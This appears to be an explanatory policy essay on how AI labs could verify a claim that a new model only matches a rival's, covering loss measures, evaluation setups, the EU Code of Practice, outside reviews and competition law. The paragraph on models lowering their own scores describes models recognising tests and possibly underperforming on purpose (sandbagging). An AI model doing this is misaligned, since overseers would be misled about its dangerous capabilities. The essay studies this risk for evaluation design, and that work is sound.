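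Computing power is difficult to hide, because training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. EU law already treats a model as posing a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, warned that this threshold was becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

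Compute is an even worse measure of a match, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A lab that triples the efficiency of its training method can use the same computing power as its rival to build a model that would have taken the rival three times as much. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought such gains were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The staff member doubted pretraining loss was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development, but thought it much better than compute alone.

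#### Pretraining loss

Before a lab teaches a model to hold a conversation or solve problems, it trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability *p*, then:

loss = the average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Raising the probability to one half would cut the loss to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

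In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures while acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. Each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

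Loss is useful because it has no maximum score that models soon reach, and a lab can measure it before finishing the product. But it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, including from reinforcement learning, in which the lab rewards the model for good answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab that judged by loss alone could have released o3 and claimed that it only matched GPT-4o.

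According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on loss would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Comparing two companies' models by loss is harder than following one company's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Anthropic can't score its models on OpenAI's private code. For a fair comparison, an outsider would need a secret set of documents that neither company had trained on. The outsider would also need to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into pieces of different sizes.

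Even one company's curve can be explained in more than one way. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. AI may have been speeding up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once.

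Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December about two capability indices that stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. When measures disagree this much, a lab that can choose its measure afterwards can usually find one on which it isn't ahead.

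The lab should therefore base its claim on tests, chosen in advance, of each dangerous skill. An overall index could help reveal a lead that those tests missed, and a sharp fall in loss would be a good reason to test again.

### Low scores that aren't real

A lab claiming only to match a rival wants low scores, unlike a company advertising its model, and low scores are much easier to produce than high ones. The lab can give its model less time, fewer tools or worse instructions. If the model in the example would solve 69% of the tasks with a good setup and 62% with a mediocre one, that 7-point difference is larger than the 5-point margin.

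The European chapter sensibly requires companies that sign up to the code to try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. They must vary the tools and the computing time, write better prompts and retrain the model where necessary. Their testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

An outsider comparing the two models would need the same access to both, and the rival has little reason to provide it. If the outsider can test the lab's new model without filters but the rival's only with them, the rival's model will refuse many of the tasks and seem weaker than it is. The new model would then appear to be ahead when it wasn't. So a lab that has only matched its rival may be unable to prove it without the rival's help.

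Open models need a tougher test, because anyone can retrain them after release. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary testing shows only the minimum that such a model can do. They recommend that testers retrain the model as an attacker would, and retest it after any significant change to its training or tools. Closed models need retesting too, because a model that once matched its rival may surpass it after the lab connects it to better software.

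Models may also lower their own scores. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a setting looked fake or that a task was a trap. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could underperform on purpose, though the study doesn't show that any did. If the rival's model did not do the same, a real lead would look like a match.

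Testers can partly address these problems by building tests from real work, keeping them secret, and briefly retraining the model on similar tasks. A large jump in its score after the retraining suggests that the first score was too low.

### Comparing safeguards

Safeguards are hard to compare from published claims because different people test them in different ways. Claude Fable 5 withstood outside testers for far longer than GPT-5.5 did and was probably harder to break, but the two groups of testers had different skills and may have set different standards for success.

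The judge could ask one team to spend 100 hours on each product, trying to get answers to the same 200 harmful requests. Suppose the team gets answers to 10 requests (5%) from the rival's product and 14 (7%) from the new one. Calculated as in the hacking example, the upper bound on the difference is about 5.9 points, so the new product's true rate might be more than twice the rival's. The lab would need many more requests to show that its safeguards were as good.

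The result would also go out of date quickly, because companies adjust their filters without announcing it and attackers find new ways around them. The testers would need permission from the rival, which might otherwise ban their accounts. Even if the safeguards matched perfectly, the release could still add harm, because people whom one product refuses can try the other.

Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises to do at least as much to reduce risk as careful competitors do, but adds the words "as far as we can tell".

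### The EU's test for similar models

The closest thing to an official rule for matching is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 2, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. It makes this judgment separately for each kind of risk, on three conditions:

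- It doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference, such as in design or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

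The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This is much like using the upper bound instead of the observed difference, though the Code doesn't give a number for the margin.

A lab couldn't easily use this rule to justify matching a rival's release, because the lab must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a lab is presumed to know enough about its own models, but about another developer's model only if it has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Anthropic would almost certainly not know enough about a closed OpenAI model. Even an open model might not qualify, because the weights alone don't show how the developer trained it.

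The reference model must also be safe in its own right. Normally its developer must have completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. This is not required for models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. So a company can't justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. Unlike OpenAI's adjustment clause and Anthropic's policy, the Code combines a comparison with an absolute standard.

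The rule is weaker on what happens after a company finds a match. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model it has found to be similarly safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to show how a company might comply, also exempts such models from the full reassessment that a company's best models otherwise need every six months. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

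This makes sense for a small update to a company's own model, since repeating every test would waste time. But when a lab follows its rivals, outsiders need to check its claim to match them, and under this rule they would stop checking once the lab had made that claim. Tse and colleagues propose a similar rule for open models. A release that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that equals them would need only standard tests. Under both rules, a company saves money and time if it finds that it has no lead, so an outsider should confirm the match before the lighter requirements apply.

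The Code also allows a long delay if the reference model loses its status. The company has six months to find another or do the assessments it skipped, which is longer than rivals have usually taken to match each other since early 2025.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have checked a lab's claims before. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

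Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

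Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a no. METR also thought contacting only the people with worrying answers could have biased the results, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

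Anthropic treated a failure to find strong evidence of danger as evidence of safety, a weakness shared by reports of "no significant difference". Its survey was too crude to distinguish a low risk from a moderate one. A reviewer caught this by reading the survey questions, which readers of the public report could not see.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also noted that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That evidence didn't exist on launch day. METR started its official review on 6 March and finished on 27 April, 81 days after the model went on sale. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and given Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the review covered neither. A lab can't use a check that takes this long to decide whether to launch a model,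 though the check can still correct the record afterward.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive details in future. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. That is better than a fee, but METR still has some reason not to annoy these companies, because it needs access to do its work.

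Anthropic's policy now sets stricter terms for some reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and have 30 days to comment publicly. But Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that the public can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, though METR did review the section on automated research.

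None of these terms requires a reviewer to test a competitor's model, so a reviewer could approve Anthropic's account of its own risks without learning whether Anthropic's latest release was more capable than OpenAI's.

### Evaluators and auditors

The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic are better placed to catch a false claim that a release only matches competitors. With access like an employee's, they could see whether staff had tried several test setups and reported the lowest score, or had tested an early version and planned to sell a later one. They could also test the new model before a rival launched, leaving only the rival's product to test afterwards.

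A follower would save time by starting its tests before its rival's launch. The European chapter considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most tests of serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently matched each other in about six weeks, so tests started only after the rival's launch would take up most of that time.

An evaluator at Anthropic doesn't have internal access to OpenAI, but an organisation with access to both companies could run the same tests on both models with their safeguards off. METR is the obvious candidate, since it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It would have to keep each company's secrets from the others, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse to take part.

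Auditors may soon be another option. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. An audit of internal controls might also establish only that a company had followed its own release procedure, not that the released model only matched a rival's.

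Still, an auditor could check whether a lab kept to a published matching rule. The auditor could confirm that the lab finalized its list of models and tests before seeing any scores, reported every attempt, and delayed the launch if the model failed. The auditor wouldn't need to be an expert on hacking, as long as a qualified team ran the tests.

### Secrecy and competition law

A promise to stay behind the best released models is much easier to check than one that also covers unreleased models, because outsiders can't buy access to those. A lab that claims its internal model is no stronger than OpenAI's internal model is guessing unless somebody has tested both.

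The labs could share that information, but competition law limits what they can safely tell each other and agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. A lab that publishes its own matching rule and follows it has not made an agreement with anyone. But if two labs agreed not to launch before a certain date, or not to exceed each other's models, they would be limiting what they sell. Even exchanging launch plans or test scores for unreleased models could create legal risk, because competitors can use such information to coordinate.

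Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies might do better with an agreement about testing, because it would be narrower and wouldn't restrict sales directly, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

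The proposal for limits on pretraining loss partly avoids this problem, because each lab would adopt the limits individually. It would be harder to defend if the labs had agreed on the numbers privately beforehand. A government could remove most of the doubt by setting the limits itself or by passing a law that lets labs agree on them.

Alternatively, the labs could give their models to an independent body that compared them and told each lab only whether it had passed. If the comparison included competitors' unreleased models, even that result would reveal something about their progress. If Anthropic learned that its new model was within 5 points of OpenAI's best internal one, it would know roughly how far OpenAI had got, and might decide to hurry. The body could avoid this by comparing each new model only with products already on sale, which is enough to check a promise not to get ahead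 of the released frontier.
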